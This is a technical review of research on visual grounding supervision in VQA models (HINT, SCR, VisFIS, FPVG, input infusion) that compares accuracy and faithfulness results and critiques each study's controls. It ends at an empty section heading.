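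Human cues gave the best grounding in both columns, but only 29.76% of HINT's correct answers and 19.78% of SCR's were properly grounded. UpDn reached 28.44% and 18.72% without any grounding supervision, so human cues improved grounding by just over one percentage point, while accuracy rose by eight or nine.

The other rows are stronger evidence that the accuracy gain doesn't depend on grounding. Training with irrelevant cues made grounding worse, as expected, but accuracy rose just as much. Training towards zero gave the worst grounding in both columns and nearly the same accuracy as SCR.

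The rank correlations between sensitivity and the human scores are less consistent. On VQA-CP, HINT's correlation was 0.102 with human cues, about 0.05 with random cues and −0.005 with irrelevant ones. But SCR's was higher with irrelevant cues (0.058) than with human ones (0.034). All the correlations are low, and SCR doesn't train the model to reproduce a full ranking, so I wouldn't conclude much from the order of the SCR results.

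CPIG also has problems as a measure. If the most sensitive region were a random one of UpDn's 36, it would be among the top three about 8% of the time, so 29.76% is well above chance. Detected boxes often overlap, so an answer that depends on the fourth-ranked box may still depend on the right object. The fine-tuned models also get many more yes/no questions right, so their scores cover a different mix of questions from UpDn's. CPIG compares gradients with human judgements, so it measures how plausible the model's reliance looks, which may differ from the reliance found by removing the regions.

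Han and colleagues argue that a measure based only on correct answers can make UpDn look well grounded. If a model finds the right object but answers wrongly, it probably isn't using that object. They therefore calculate how often the model finds a relevant object when its answer is right, and subtract how often it does so when its answer is wrong. A model that relies on the object should show a large difference.

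| | Relevant object found, right answers | Relevant object found, wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 44.27% | 40.63% | 3.64 |
| HINT, human cues | 45.21% | 34.87% | 10.34 |
| HINT, inverted cues | 42.01% | 39.11% | 2.90 |
| CSS-V, human cues | 42.72% | 31.28% | 11.44 |
| CSS-V, inverted cues | 41.38% | 34.93% | 6.45 |

(The paper prints 3.91 for UpDn's difference, which doesn't match its own two percentages.)

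By this measure the human cues made a clear difference to HINT, even though accuracy was almost the same with inverted cues. The cues may have changed how the model reached its answers without changing how many it got right. But Han and colleagues use the model's attention weights to decide whether it "found" an object, and in UpDn those weights had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with the effect of masking objects. Masking the relevant objects in the images given to the two HINT models would better test whether one relies on them more.

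### What else could explain the gain

The control shows that a model can get the whole gain without human information about relevance. It doesn't strictly prove that human and random cues work the same way, because human cues could have improved one model's use of the image while random cues reduced other models' reliance on the prior, with each effect adding eight points. But three kinds of uninformative cue and a loss with no cues produced nearly the same score, so a common cause is much more likely than a coincidence.

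The common cause might not be regularisation alone, because all the HINT versions trained on the same questions. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* points out that the questions with human attention maps happen to have answer frequencies closer to those of the VQA-CP test than the full training set does. Fine-tuning on them could therefore help whatever the cues are. Shrestha and colleagues don't report fine-tuning on those questions with the answer loss alone, which would test this explanation.

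Two other results suggest that the choice of questions isn't the main explanation. In experiments by Selvaraju and colleagues, attention alignment used the same human maps but didn't raise accuracy on VQA-CP. Training towards zero also worked on randomly chosen questions. Neither result rules out a smaller contribution.

The human cues may also have been less informative than they seem, because the detected features sometimes lack the relevant information, as Reich and Schultz argue. The control is good evidence that human cues added almost nothing to accuracy with these losses and detected features, but it doesn't rule out a benefit under better conditions. Two years later, *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) reported a gain from a different training objective that did not occur with random cues.

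A similar control on a current vision-language model separates accuracy from reliance more directly. In *Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?*, Yan, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write the coordinates of relevant objects while reasoning about an image. They then repeated the training, replacing increasing shares of the coordinates with random ones.

To check whether the trained models relied on the coordinates they wrote, the researchers replaced each coordinate with a random one as soon as it appeared and let the model continue. On a spatial reasoning test, this lowered accuracy by 3.63 points for the model trained on correct coordinates, but by only 0.15 points for the one trained entirely on random coordinates. Training on correct coordinates therefore made the model rely more on the locations it wrote.

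Without this interference, accuracy on spatial reasoning and perception stayed roughly the same no matter how many of the training coordinates were random. But accuracy on a counting test fell steadily as the share of random coordinates rose. Correct locations seem to have mattered for counting because the model has to keep track of many similar objects, which are hard to tell apart in words.

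## 2022: an objective that does worse with random regions (VisFIS)

HINT and SCR gained as much from random regions as from human ones, but both methods only compare gradients, so a different loss might make better use of the human information. Ying and colleagues tried this in 2022 with VisFIS (Visual Feature Importance Supervision), which also trains the model on altered images that lack either the relevant or the irrelevant regions. VisFIS raised accuracy on three datasets, but with random cues it made the model less accurate than ordinary training without cues.

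### Four added objectives

VisFIS first splits each image's regions into relevant and irrelevant ones by applying a threshold to their relevance scores s. The threshold for VQA-HAT is 0.55, so in the example of green bananas in a crate, the bananas (0.8) count as relevant, while the crate (0.5) and price sign (0.2) do not. Training then adds four terms to the usual answer loss.

The model should give the correct answer y* when it receives only the relevant regions:

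L_suff = −log p(y* | question, relevant regions).

It should be uncertain when it receives only the irrelevant regions. This term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output and the uniform distribution U, which gives every candidate answer the same probability:

L_unc = KL(U ‖ p(· | question, irrelevant regions)).

The other two terms use the whole image and the importance g of each region, which VisFIS calculates as HINT does. After scaling g to unit length, VisFIS penalises all the importance that falls on irrelevant regions:

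L_inv = Σ |g_r| / ‖g‖, over the irrelevant regions.

It also rewards agreement between the importances and the relevance scores, measured by the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers:

L_align = −cos(s, g).

The paper prints this term without the minus sign, but training has to increase the cosine. In the UpDn experiments, all four terms have weight 1. Unlike HINT's ranking loss, the cosine doesn't change when all the importances shrink by the same factor, so a model can't reduce L_align just by becoming less sensitive to the image.

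Models A and B from the first banana example show what each term can detect. Both attend mostly to the bananas, but only Model B's answer depends on them. Suppose "yellow" and "green" are the only candidate answers and a softmax turns their scores into probabilities.

| Loss term | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| L_suff (bananas only) | 1.82 | 0.01 |
| L_unc (crate and sign only) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
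| L_inv | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| L_align | −0.91 | −0.91 |

When only the bananas remain, Model A gives the correct answer "green" a probability of 16% and Model B gives it 99%. When only the crate and the sign remain, Model A still gives "yellow" 87%, compared with 69% for Model B. The two models score the same in each of the last two rows because Model B's importances are exactly 20 times Model A's, and the terms in those rows ignore scale. In this example, only the terms that remove regions favour Model B.

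L_unc also acts directly on the language prior, which HINT and SCR do not. If the input shows no bananas, the model should have no preference for "yellow", however common that answer was in training. But a completely uniform output goes too far, because it gives "tennis" the same probability as "yellow" even when the question is about color. This may be why L_unc did little when Ying and colleagues used it alone. On CLEVR-XAI, a dataset of computer-generated scenes, it raised UpDn's OOD accuracy by 1.5 points and left in-distribution accuracy almost unchanged.

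### How VisFIS removes a region

VisFIS keeps a region's box in UpDn's input and replaces the region's feature vector with a vector of all −1s, rather than deleting the region.

Ying and colleagues chose to replace the features of removed boxes with −1s after comparing five replacements on held-out CLEVR-XAI questions. When they trained with L_suff and L_align, accuracy was 70.67% with −1s and 68.55% with zeros. Adding random noise or substituting a box from another example gave results in between, while shuffling the features of the removed boxes gave only 46.10%. An earlier method for image classifiers that relies on shuffling also did badly when they applied it to VQA-HAT, scoring 17.98% on OOD questions, more than ten points below plain UpDn.

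A model may process shuffled features as objects that aren't in the photograph, while it can easily identify a vector of −1s as a gap if it was trained on such vectors. A model that wasn't may respond to them oddly, which affects any test that compares it with one that was.

### Results on three datasets

CLEVR-XAI contains images of simple shapes, with an exact outline of the objects relevant to each question. In GQA, the program that generated each question identifies the relevant objects. Only VQA-HAT has cues from people. Ying and colleagues used about 83,000 training questions from CLEVR-XAI, 101,000 from GQA and 36,000 from VQA-HAT, and restricted the main VQA-HAT results to "other" questions.

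The OOD tests group questions by their opening words, much as VQA-CP does, but split each group 80 to 20 between the in-distribution and OOD sets instead of putting it entirely on one side. The researchers chose their settings on held-out in-distribution questions from CLEVR-XAI, which avoids tuning on the OOD test.

The table gives OOD accuracy for UpDn. "Random subsets" is a second baseline without cues. It also trains the model to answer correctly when a random selection of regions is missing, and the selection changes each time a question comes up in training.

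| | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 36.80% | 31.80% | 28.76% |
| UpDn, random subsets | 39.08% | 31.65% | 29.34% |
| HINT | 37.96% | 31.99% | 27.38% |
| SCR | 37.31% | 31.61% | 28.26% |
| VisFIS | 43.78% | 34.88% | 31.21% |
| VisFIS, random cues | 33.28% | 29.93% | 27.51% |

VisFIS also raised accuracy on the in-distribution tests, from 71.37% to 72.82% on CLEVR-XAI, from 51.82% to 54.81% on GQA, and from 37.53% to 38.75% on VQA-HAT. HINT and SCR lost accuracy on such tests in the 2020 experiments, so forgetting the prior doesn't explain VisFIS's gain.

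Neither HINT nor SCR significantly beat the better of the two baselines on any of the three datasets. The VQA-HAT results leave out yes/no questions, which produced most of the two methods' gains on VQA-CP. The researchers also trained UpDn from scratch with each added loss, whereas the original methods fine-tuned an already trained model.

The seven-point gain on CLEVR-XAI is unusually large. When Ying and colleagues divided the same dataset in three other ways, VisFIS beat UpDn by 2.4, 2.6 and 3.4 points on the OOD tests. It also helped less with LXMERT, a larger model pretrained on images and text, raising OOD accuracy on CLEVR-XAI from 73.76% to 74.83%, compared with 74.56% for HINT. On a larger version of the GQA split, Reich and Schultz measured a gain from VisFIS of 0.9 points with ordinary detected features and 3.3 points after correcting the training input.

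On VQA-HAT, the human attention dataset, VisFIS beat the better baseline by 1.9 points on OOD questions and 0.8 points on in-distribution ones. Both gains are statistically significant, but they are smaller than those on the other two datasets. Deblurring maps are less precise than CLEVR-XAI's outlines, and questions written by people refer less directly to particular objects. Either difference could explain the smaller gains.

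### Why random cues lower the score

Ying and colleagues conclude from the last row of the table that the human information causes the improvement. This inference needs some care, because random cues are not neutral in this objective.

Suppose the random cues mark only the price sign as relevant. L_suff then trains the model to answer "green" from an image showing only the sign. The bananas are missing, so the model can do this only by memorising the example or guessing from the question. L_unc also trains it to be uncertain when it can see the bananas, which teaches it to ignore the evidence it needs. HINT with random cues never trains the model to answer correctly from an image without the relevant object, so it does much less damage.

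The researchers tested this by giving random cues to one term at a time on CLEVR-XAI and correct cues to the other three.

| Term with random cues | In-distribution | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.82% | 43.78% |
| L_suff | 69.93% | 36.70% |
| L_unc | 72.51% | 41.87% |
| L_align | 71.27% | 39.58% |
| L_inv | 72.59% | 44.20% |

Random cues in L_suff alone cancel the entire OOD gain. Random cues in L_inv do no harm, so the information about which regions are irrelevant seems to contribute nothing through that term. However, L_inv with correct cues raised accuracy by two points when used alone.

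On CLEVR-XAI, accuracy was 10.5 points higher with correct cues than with random ones. Only the 7.0-point gain over UpDn from correct cues is relevant to whether the cues help, because the other 3.5 points come from random cues lowering accuracy below UpDn's.

Even the gain could overstate the benefit of the cues, because some of it could come from training on incomplete images, whichever regions are missing. The baseline with random subsets controls for this. In the random-cue version of VisFIS, the same regions are missing every time a question appears in training, so the bananas may never be present when the model trains on L_suff. With random subsets, the selection changes each time, so the bananas are often present and the model learns to answer with regions missing. Training on random subsets raised OOD accuracy on CLEVR-XAI from 36.80% to 39.08% without any cues. VisFIS still scored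 4.7 points higher than this baseline, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.3 to 6.1.

This comparison is fairer, but VisFIS differs from the random-subset baseline in its other three terms as well as in its cues. The researchers also ran an ablation, training with one or two terms at a time, which allows a more closely matched comparison. All these figures are for CLEVR-XAI. The last column is the rank correlation between the model's importances and the relevance scores.

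| Added terms | OOD accuracy | Agreement with cues |
|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 36.80% | 0.288 |
| L_suff with random subsets | 39.08% | 0.173 |
| L_suff | 40.91% | 0.163 |
| L_unc | 38.34% | 0.086 |
| L_inv | 38.88% | 0.286 |
| L_align | 41.61% | 0.372 |
| L_suff and L_align | 41.63% | 0.357 |
| L_suff and L_unc | 41.54% | 0.234 |
| All four (VisFIS) | 43.78% | 0.227 |

L_suff alone improved the score by 4.1 points with the correct regions and by 1.8 points less with random subsets, so most of the gain did not require knowing which regions mattered.

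L_align had the largest effect of any single term, 4.8 points, which is surprising because it is the term most like HINT. Its cosine may work better than HINT's ranking loss. The test of L_align alone also used a different measure of importance, which averages gradients over inputs between the real features and the vector of −1s. The paper has no result for L_align alone with random cues, which would best show whether HINT's basic idea works with a better loss. The full objective did 4.2 points worse when L_align had random cues, so the cues probably do matter here.

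It would also help to train all four terms with random cues that change every epoch, like the variable random cues in the 2020 experiments. L_suff would then work much like the random-subset baseline and should do little harm. Other researchers could start from the code that Ying and colleagues released, which reuses parts of the 2020 study's code and switches to random cues with a single setting.

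There is good evidence that correct cues help, because VisFIS beat both baselines on in-distribution and OOD questions in three datasets. The size of the gain is less certain, but four or five points is probably too high an estimate for most datasets and splits.

### When agreement with people predicts a correct answer

Across the UpDn models that Ying and colleagues trained on CLEVR-XAI, the correlation between average agreement with the cues and accuracy was only 0.14 ± 0.19. VisFIS was the most accurate model, but it agreed less with the cues than plain UpDn did (0.227 compared with 0.288). These results count against Selvaraju and colleagues' assumption that accuracy improves because the model's importances come to resemble human ones.

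The researchers suggest that agreement matters only where the explanation is faithful. To test this, they looked at about four million predictions. They calculated each region's importance by replacing all the others and recording how the model's answer score changed, a measure they call keep-one-in. If an explanation is faithful, keeping only the regions it ranks highest should leave the probability of the model's answer about the same, and removing them should lower it. They tested both with the top 10%, 25% and 50% of regions and averaged the changes.

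When the explanation was highly faithful, predictions with the greatest agreement had about a 90% chance of being correct, and those with the least agreement had about a 12.5% chance. Agreement had essentially no relation to correctness when the explanation was unfaithful. Ying and colleagues found the same pattern on GQA and VQA-HAT and with LXMERT, though it was weaker in some cases.

The result makes sense because an explanation that doesn't describe what the model relied on can resemble a human map only by coincidence. If a faithful explanation highlights the wrong objects, the model probably relied on them, and in CLEVR-XAI the wrong objects rarely contain the answer.

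Faithfulness here depends on the model's confidence, which may be a problem. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.2, removing regions can't lower that by more than 0.2. That drop is too small for the worst group on the test that keeps the top regions, which requires at least 0.25, and for the best group on the test that removes them, which requires at least 0.4. Low confidence affects the two tests in opposite directions, but the pattern appears in both, so confidence is unlikely to explain all of it.

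The pattern is still a correlation, as the paper acknowledges. An easy question with one obvious object could produce both a correct answer and a human-like explanation without either causing the other.

In photographs, a model may also rely on evidence that is different from what people use but equally good. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which compares heat maps from vision-language models with human attention, describes a model that used the surface and lines of a court to answer correctly, while people looked at the players.

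Faithfulness also helps explain how a model can be accurate while agreeing little with people. Among models with low average agreement, 51% of low-agreement predictions had explanations in the least faithful group, compared with 2% among models with medium average agreement. Low agreement in the first group of models is therefore often a better sign of an unfaithful explanation than of a wrong answer.

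The ablation suggests another reason for VisFIS's low score. Agreement fell most when the researchers trained with L_suff or L_unc alone, and it fell just as much with random subsets, which involve no cues. A model that treats all irrelevant regions alike will rank them in a roughly arbitrary order, which lowers its rank correlation. So VisFIS may depend more on the right objects than UpDn does and still have a lower correlation.

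### Training an explanation without changing what the model relies on

VisFIS trains gradients, but the agreement figures come from keep-one-in. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) shows why it is sensible to test with a different measure from the one used in training. They trained a text classifier to judge whether reviews were positive or negative, and added a loss that made its attention match the words people had marked as reasons. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the score for how well its attention picked out those words rose from 35.6 to 78.6. Measured with DecompX, a method that traces information through all the layers and was not used in training, the score rose only from 57.5 to 57.8.

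Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model satisfied the loss in its top layer but kept using other words in the layers below. Average accuracy on reviews from other sources still improved slightly, so the improvement didn't come from greater reliance on the marked words.

They then forced the model to match the human-marked words much more closely, using a measure that combines attention from every layer. This time the DecompX score rose to 81.3, showing that the model relied more on those words. But its F1 score fell by 1.5 to 2.5 points on all four sets of reviews from other sources. At least for judging reviews, relying more on the words people marked made the model generalise worse.

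UpDn has only one attention step and few layers after it, so it is less able to satisfy a loss in one part of the network and compute the answer in another. On CLEVR-XAI, training with L_align alone raised the keep-one-in agreement from 0.288 to 0.372, even though training used a different measure, gradients. OOD accuracy also rose.

Supervision did not generally make UpDn's explanations more faithful. Models that did better when the researchers kept the top regions tended to do worse when the researchers removed those regions, and most of the supervised models showed the same trade-off as the unsupervised ones. The combination of L_suff and L_unc was an exception. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (Jojic, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites VisFIS, HINT and SCR for the claim that supervising visual evidence can improve both performance and faithfulness. The VisFIS paper supports the claim about performance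 much better than the one about faithfulness.

Results for other models are more favourable. *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained image classifiers with outlines of the relevant objects. Its loss subtracts the average of a gradient-based heat map inside the outline from the average outside it. The paper reports that this improved faithfulness by more than 35% compared with recent methods, while accuracy was better or about the same. So training can make explanations more faithful without improving accuracy much.

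### "Right reason" measures and accuracy on new questions

Ying and colleagues also tested whether VisFIS makes models right for the right reasons, using three measures that match its aims. The figures below are for UpDn on CLEVR-XAI.

| | UpDn | Random subsets | VisFIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with only the relevant regions | 48.82% | 73.59% | 76.65% |
| Same answer after adding irrelevant regions | 77.89% | 92.59% | 91.72% |
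| Confidence without the relevant regions (lower is better) | 55.17% | 60.93% | 43.64% |

VisFIS beats UpDn on all three measures, but random subsets account for 25 points of its 28-point lead on the first and score slightly higher than VisFIS on the second. UpDn was not trained on vectors of −1s, which probably explains much of its poor performance. The cues made a large difference only to confidence without the relevant regions, which L_unc trains the model to lower.

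If these measures capture good reasoning, they should help predict which models do well on OOD questions. Ying and colleagues calculated the measures on in-distribution data for about a hundred UpDn models. They fitted a formula for OOD accuracy on 90 models, tested it on the other ten, and repeated this 10,000 times with different splits.

In-distribution accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with out-of-distribution accuracy. Adding the three measures lowered the correlation to 0.852, and adding the agreement and faithfulness scores instead lowered it to 0.861. On the models used for fitting, the three measures raised the correlation only from 0.870 to 0.874, so the formula was mostly fitting noise. Only the model's average confidence helped, raising the correlation to 0.907, but it made the prediction worse with LXMERT.

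The measures did no better for LXMERT or on VQA-HAT. On GQA they raised the correlation from 0.859 to 0.875, but each test there used only five models, so such a small difference means little.

Ying and colleagues still consider the measures reasonable aims for a model, but they no longer recommend them for predicting OOD performance. They also suggest that the measures may be no better than in-distribution accuracy as a test of reasoning. The correlations don't establish this, because OOD accuracy is itself an unreliable sign of good reasoning, as the results on VQA-CP showed. A measure could correctly describe whether a model relies on the relevant objects and still fail to predict its OOD accuracy.

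## 2023 and 2024: testing reliance by removing objects

In 2023, Reich and colleagues introduced Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding (FPVG), a score that measures a model's reliance on relevant objects by removing objects from its input. In two papers from 2024, Reich and Schultz used FPVG to investigate why grounding supervision has an unreliable effect on accuracy. They found that the model's input often lacks the relevant objects, and that a model can pass the usual out-of-distribution (OOD) tests without relying on those objects.

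### Three runs of the same question

FPVG requires a list of the relevant objects for each question, which GQA provides. The model answers each question three times: with all the detected objects, with only the relevant ones, and with only the irrelevant ones. The answer counts as grounded if

a_all = a_rel and a_all ≠ a_irrel,

where a_all, a_rel and a_irrel are the answers from the three runs. A model's FPVG score is the percentage of questions that meet both conditions. It doesn't matter whether the answer is correct, because a model can rely on the right object and still misjudge it.

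A detected box counts as relevant if the area it shares with an annotated relevant object is more than half of their combined area. It counts as irrelevant if it covers no more than a quarter of any relevant object. Boxes that meet neither condition appear only in the run with all objects. With the main detector, an average image had 91 boxes, of which 5 were relevant and 62 irrelevant. The test kept only questions with at least one detected box of each kind, about 114,000 of the 132,000 test questions.

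Suppose the question is "What color are the bananas?" and the photograph shows green bananas in a crate beside a price sign. These (invented) answers illustrate the four possible outcomes:

| Grounding | Answer | All objects | Bananas only | Crate and sign only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Right | green | green | yellow |
| Good | Wrong | brown | brown | yellow |
| Bad | Right | green | yellow | green |
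| Bad | Wrong | yellow | yellow | yellow |

The first row matches Model B from the earlier example, whose answer depends on the bananas. In the second row, the model relies on the bananas but gets their colour wrong. In the third, it answers "green" because of the crate, so removing the crate changes the answer. The last row matches Model A, which answers from the question alone. Models A and B had identical attention weights, but FPVG distinguishes them.

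The run with only irrelevant objects is needed because a model that ignored the image would always keep its answer when only the relevant objects remained. On a smaller version of GQA, UpDn kept its answer on about 78% of questions when it saw only the relevant objects, but it also changed its answer when it saw only the irrelevant ones on just 17.5% of questions. UpDn therefore gave the same answer in all three runs on about 60% of the questions.

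To check the score against other measures, Reich and colleagues used each measure to rank objects by their importance to UpDn, then compared the top-ranked objects with the relevant ones. When they ranked objects by the effect of leaving each one out, the match was 29.8% on grounded questions and 16.0% on the rest. Ranking by attention gave 60.9% and 26.6%, and ranking by gradients gave 10.4% and 8.5%, so gradients barely distinguished the two groups of questions.

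### When the usual answer is also the right one

FPVG can misclassify an answer when the language prior is also correct. If the bananas in the photograph are yellow, Model B answers "yellow" both with all the objects and with only the bananas. Without the bananas, it relies on the language prior and answers "yellow" again. FPVG therefore counts the answer as ungrounded, although Model B uses the bananas exactly as before.

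Yes/no questions have the same problem. Suppose a model relies entirely on the relevant objects and answers "no" whenever they are missing. Every "no" it gives with all the objects present counts as ungrounded, so if half of its answers are "no", it can't score above 50%.

A measure based on probabilities would partly avoid this. With yellow bananas (greenness 0 in the earlier formula), Model B gives "yellow" a probability of 85%, and removing the bananas lowers this to 69%. Two existing measures record such changes. Sufficiency is the drop in the answer's probability when only the relevant objects remain, and comprehensiveness is the drop when only the irrelevant ones remain.

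Reich and colleagues had two reasons for preferring to count changed answers. Researchers usually average sufficiency and comprehensiveness separately over a dataset, which hides the many questions that score well on one and badly on the other. The probability of the original answer can also stay almost the same while another answer overtakes it. Both objections are reasonable, but FPVG loses sensitivity to smaller effects by counting only changed answers.

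### Scores by architecture

The table shows results on GQA for the questions that FPVG can test. MAC attends to the image in several steps. MCAN and OSCAR+ are Transformers, networks built from many layers of attention, and OSCAR+ is also extensively pretrained on images and text. MMN is a Transformer that first translates the question into a sequence of operations. DFOL and VLR also parse the question separately from searching the image, and VLR finds its answer with fixed rules.

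| Model | Accuracy, all objects | Accuracy, irrelevant objects only | FPVG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 59.20% | 44.33% | 22.59% |
| UpDn | 57.99% | 44.32% | 25.44% |
| UpDn with HINT | 57.95% | 42.98% | 26.03% |
| MCAN | 65.78% | 44.62% | 26.37% |
| OSCAR+ | 69.96% | 50.24% | 26.37% |
| MMN | 68.23% | 43.93% | 28.22% |
| DFOL | 57.45% | 36.70% | 30.22% |
| UpDn with VisFIS | 60.01% | 43.25% | 32.58% |
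| UpDn with OSCAR+'s object features | 64.81% | 43.00% | 33.19% |
| VLR | 57.39% | 35.99% | 36.23% |

OSCAR+ was the most accurate model, but it answered half of the questions correctly with all the relevant objects removed. VLR had the best grounding but one of the lowest accuracies. A high GQA score is therefore a poor measure of how much a model relies on the right objects.

UpDn's FPVG score rose by almost eight points when it used OSCAR+'s object features. With the same features, the simpler UpDn was better grounded than OSCAR+ (33.19% compared with 26.37%) but less accurate. Reich and colleagues warn against comparing scores across detectors, since each detector produces a different set of relevant objects and test questions. Comparing UpDn and OSCAR+ on the same features avoids most of this problem.

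HINT hardly changed UpDn's grounding, while VisFIS raised it by seven points. VisFIS trains the model on images that lack either the relevant or the irrelevant regions, much like the inputs in FPVG, so its result isn't entirely independent evidence. Accuracy with only the relevant objects rose from 58.51% to 63.71%, but accuracy with only the irrelevant ones fell by just one point. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the model handling images with missing objects better.

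### Grounding and errors on OOD questions

Reich and colleagues then tested whether poor grounding does more harm when the answer frequencies change. They trained several models on the smaller version of GQA, which has in-distribution and OOD test sets, and calculated the ratio of right to wrong answers. Converting these ratios to percentages shows that UpDn's accuracy on grounded questions fell from about 57% in-distribution to 44% OOD. On ungrounded questions it fell further, from about 53% to 30%. The other trained models showed the same pattern.

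One would expect this if many ungrounded answers come from the language prior, which is often right in-distribution and usually wrong on the OOD test. But better grounding might not prevent the errors, because a badly recognised object, for instance, could cause both an ungrounded answer and a wrong one.

The pattern also depends on the run with irrelevant objects. When the researchers dropped that run and counted every answer that stayed the same with only the relevant objects as "grounded", accuracy fell more on the "grounded" questions than on the others. They took this reversal and an implausible ranking of the models as signs that the simpler measure was faulty. Unexpected results are a weak reason to reject a measure, but the point about models that ignore the image is a good reason to keep the third run.

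Better-grounded models weren't always more accurate. MMN answered 36.48% of the OOD questions correctly and UpDn 30.83%, although MMN had a slightly lower FPVG score (17.88% compared with 19.33%). MMN made better use of the grounding it had, answering about 55% of its grounded OOD questions correctly.

### What FPVG needs

FPVG is practical only when the input consists of separate objects that researchers can remove. It also depends heavily on the annotations. Reich and colleagues give the example of a question about the colour of a soccer player's jersey. The annotation lists one player, but several teammates are visible. The teammates count as irrelevant, so a model that correctly reads the colour from their jerseys will look ungrounded.

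Researchers have since adapted the idea to vision-language models. *FiVL* (2024) identifies the parts of a question and answer that refer to something visible, masks the matching areas of the image, and calculates a "Visual Reliance Score". *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) examines models that include pieces of the image in their written reasoning. It uses GPT-4o to check whether these pieces support the answer and whether GPT-4o can answer from them alone. Much like FPVG's run with only relevant objects, this tests whether the pieces contain enough evidence, but it can't show whether the original model used that evidence, because GPT-4o does the answering.

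### Questions whose evidence is missing from the input

Grounding supervision can teach a model to rely on an object only if the object is in the model's input. In Reich and Schultz's examples, a model can't properly answer "Is the truck's back door open?" if the detector missed the truck, or "What is the cow doing?" if the detector misidentified the cow. The photograph contains the evidence in both cases, but UpDn receives only the detector's output.

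To find out how often this happens, they needed to know what each feature vector contained, so they replaced the usual features with symbolic ones. Each has 300 numbers for the object's name, 300 for its attributes (such as "green" or "wooden") and 4 for its position. Only 30% of the GQA training questions had all the relevant objects in the input with the right content, as did 27% of the in-distribution test questions and 26% of the OOD test questions.

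Some of the other 70% are still answerable, since a model may need only some of the annotated objects or details. Ordinary features may also carry more information than symbolic ones. If the detector labels a cow as a horse, the ordinary vector can still carry some information about the cow, while the symbolic vector contains only "horse". Even so, the figure suggests that earlier experiments often trained models to rely on regions that didn't contain the annotated information.

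### Spatial and semantic matching

Spatial matching, the usual way of choosing cues, makes this worse. It sets a detected object's cue to its overlap with the annotated relevant object, regardless of the label the detector assigns. If the detector labels the bananas "gloves", that object still gets a high cue because it is in the right place. Training then pushes the model to base the answer "green" on an object labeled "gloves".

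Semantic matching also requires the detected name and attributes to match the annotation. Objects that meet both requirements get the highest cue, and all others get the lowest. Spatial matching marked an average of 5.4 objects per training question as relevant, while semantic matching marked only 2.6. So more than half of the objects marked by spatial matching had the wrong content.

Semantic matching alone can't help if the bananas are missing from the input. Reich and Schultz therefore corrected the training input, a step they call infusion. If a relevant object was in the right place but had the wrong name or attributes, they replaced these with the annotated ones. They added relevant objects that were missing, left irrelevant objects unchanged, and never corrected the test input.

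### Accuracy with corrected training inputs

The table gives OOD accuracy on the roughly 42,000 questions whose relevant objects were fully represented in the detected features. The matching method doesn't affect the first row, because plain UpDn uses no cues.

| | Detected features, spatial cues | Infusion, spatial cues | Infusion, semantic cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 55.92% | 62.54% | 62.54% |
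| With attention alignment | 55.25% | 63.99% | 66.17% |
| With HINT | 54.83% | 63.43% | 64.17% |
| With SCR | 56.13% | 63.92% | 64.34% |
| With VisFIS | 57.60% | 66.40% | 68.84% |

Infusion raised accuracy by 6.6 points without any cues. Adding VisFIS with semantic cues raised it another 6.3 points, compared with 1.7 points on the original input. Reich and Schultz conclude that earlier evaluations hid much of the benefit of grounding supervision.

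The gains were much smaller on the full OOD test, where about three-quarters of the questions lack some of the evidence. UpDn's accuracy rose from 43.18% to 45.40% with infusion and to 48.67% with both infusion and VisFIS. On the full in-distribution test, its accuracy fell slightly, from 62.12% to 61.16% with infusion and to 61.33% with both.

Attention alignment also did much better with the corrected input. It lowered accuracy slightly on the original input, as it had in some of the 2019 results, but with infusion and semantic cues it raised accuracy by 3.6 points and beat both HINT and SCR. The loss here was based on the cosine between weights and cues, not on HINT's ranking. The explanation from 2019 was that the layers after the attention step can learn not to use its output. That is still possible, but if the attended object reliably contains the answer, using the output reduces the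 answer loss. It helps much less if the attended "bananas" are often gloves.

One result in the paper's appendix makes the value of the cues less certain. Reich and Schultz also trained UpDn on fully annotated scenes, in which every object was correct, and tested it on detected features as before. Without cues, it scored 63.78% on the same OOD questions, slightly more than with infusion. It scored 63.15% with VisFIS and 62.52% with attention alignment, so neither helped. HINT and SCR raised the score by less than a point. If cues helped whenever the relevant information was present, they should have helped here too. Reich and Schultz suggest that clear and complete training inputs already produce good grounding, which would leave less for the cues to add.

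Results for LXMERT, the larger pretrained model, were also mixed. Infusion raised its accuracy from 64.18% to 69.90%. From there, VisFIS with semantic cues raised it to 72.73%, HINT lowered it to 67.66%, and SCR made almost no difference.

### Human attention maps with corrected inputs

The cues in these experiments came from the program that generated GQA's questions. On the VQA-HAT questions, where the cues come from people, the benefit was inconsistent. The figures below are again for OOD questions with fully represented evidence, averaged over five training runs. The FPVG scores use spatial matching.

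| | Accuracy | FPVG |
|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 26.84% | 20.45% |
| UpDn, infusion | 28.56% | 21.44% |
| With attention alignment, infusion | 26.63% | 27.67% |
| With HINT, infusion | 28.90% | 22.49% |
| With SCR, infusion | 28.34% | 20.98% |
| With VisFIS, infusion | 28.62% | 33.47% |

Accuracy in individual runs differed from these averages by up to two or three points, so the differences in accuracy mean little. VisFIS raised the FPVG score by 12 points over infusion alone, but accuracy stayed the same. Attention alignment also improved grounding, but accuracy was, if anything, lower.

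Reich and Schultz don't draw a firm conclusion from this, because they could correct much less of the input. The annotations for these photographs cover only 80 kinds of object, compared with 1,702 in GQA, and include no attributes. Infusion can change "gloves" to "banana", but it can't add that the banana is green. The deblurring maps also don't name objects, so the researchers had to infer the relevant ones from the sharpened areas. Many questions also can't be answered from a list of object names.

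These are good reasons not to treat the VQA-HAT result as a failure of human cues. But they also mean the strongest evidence for grounding supervision comes from questions that a program generated from object annotations, and the cues came from the same program.

### The missing random-cue control

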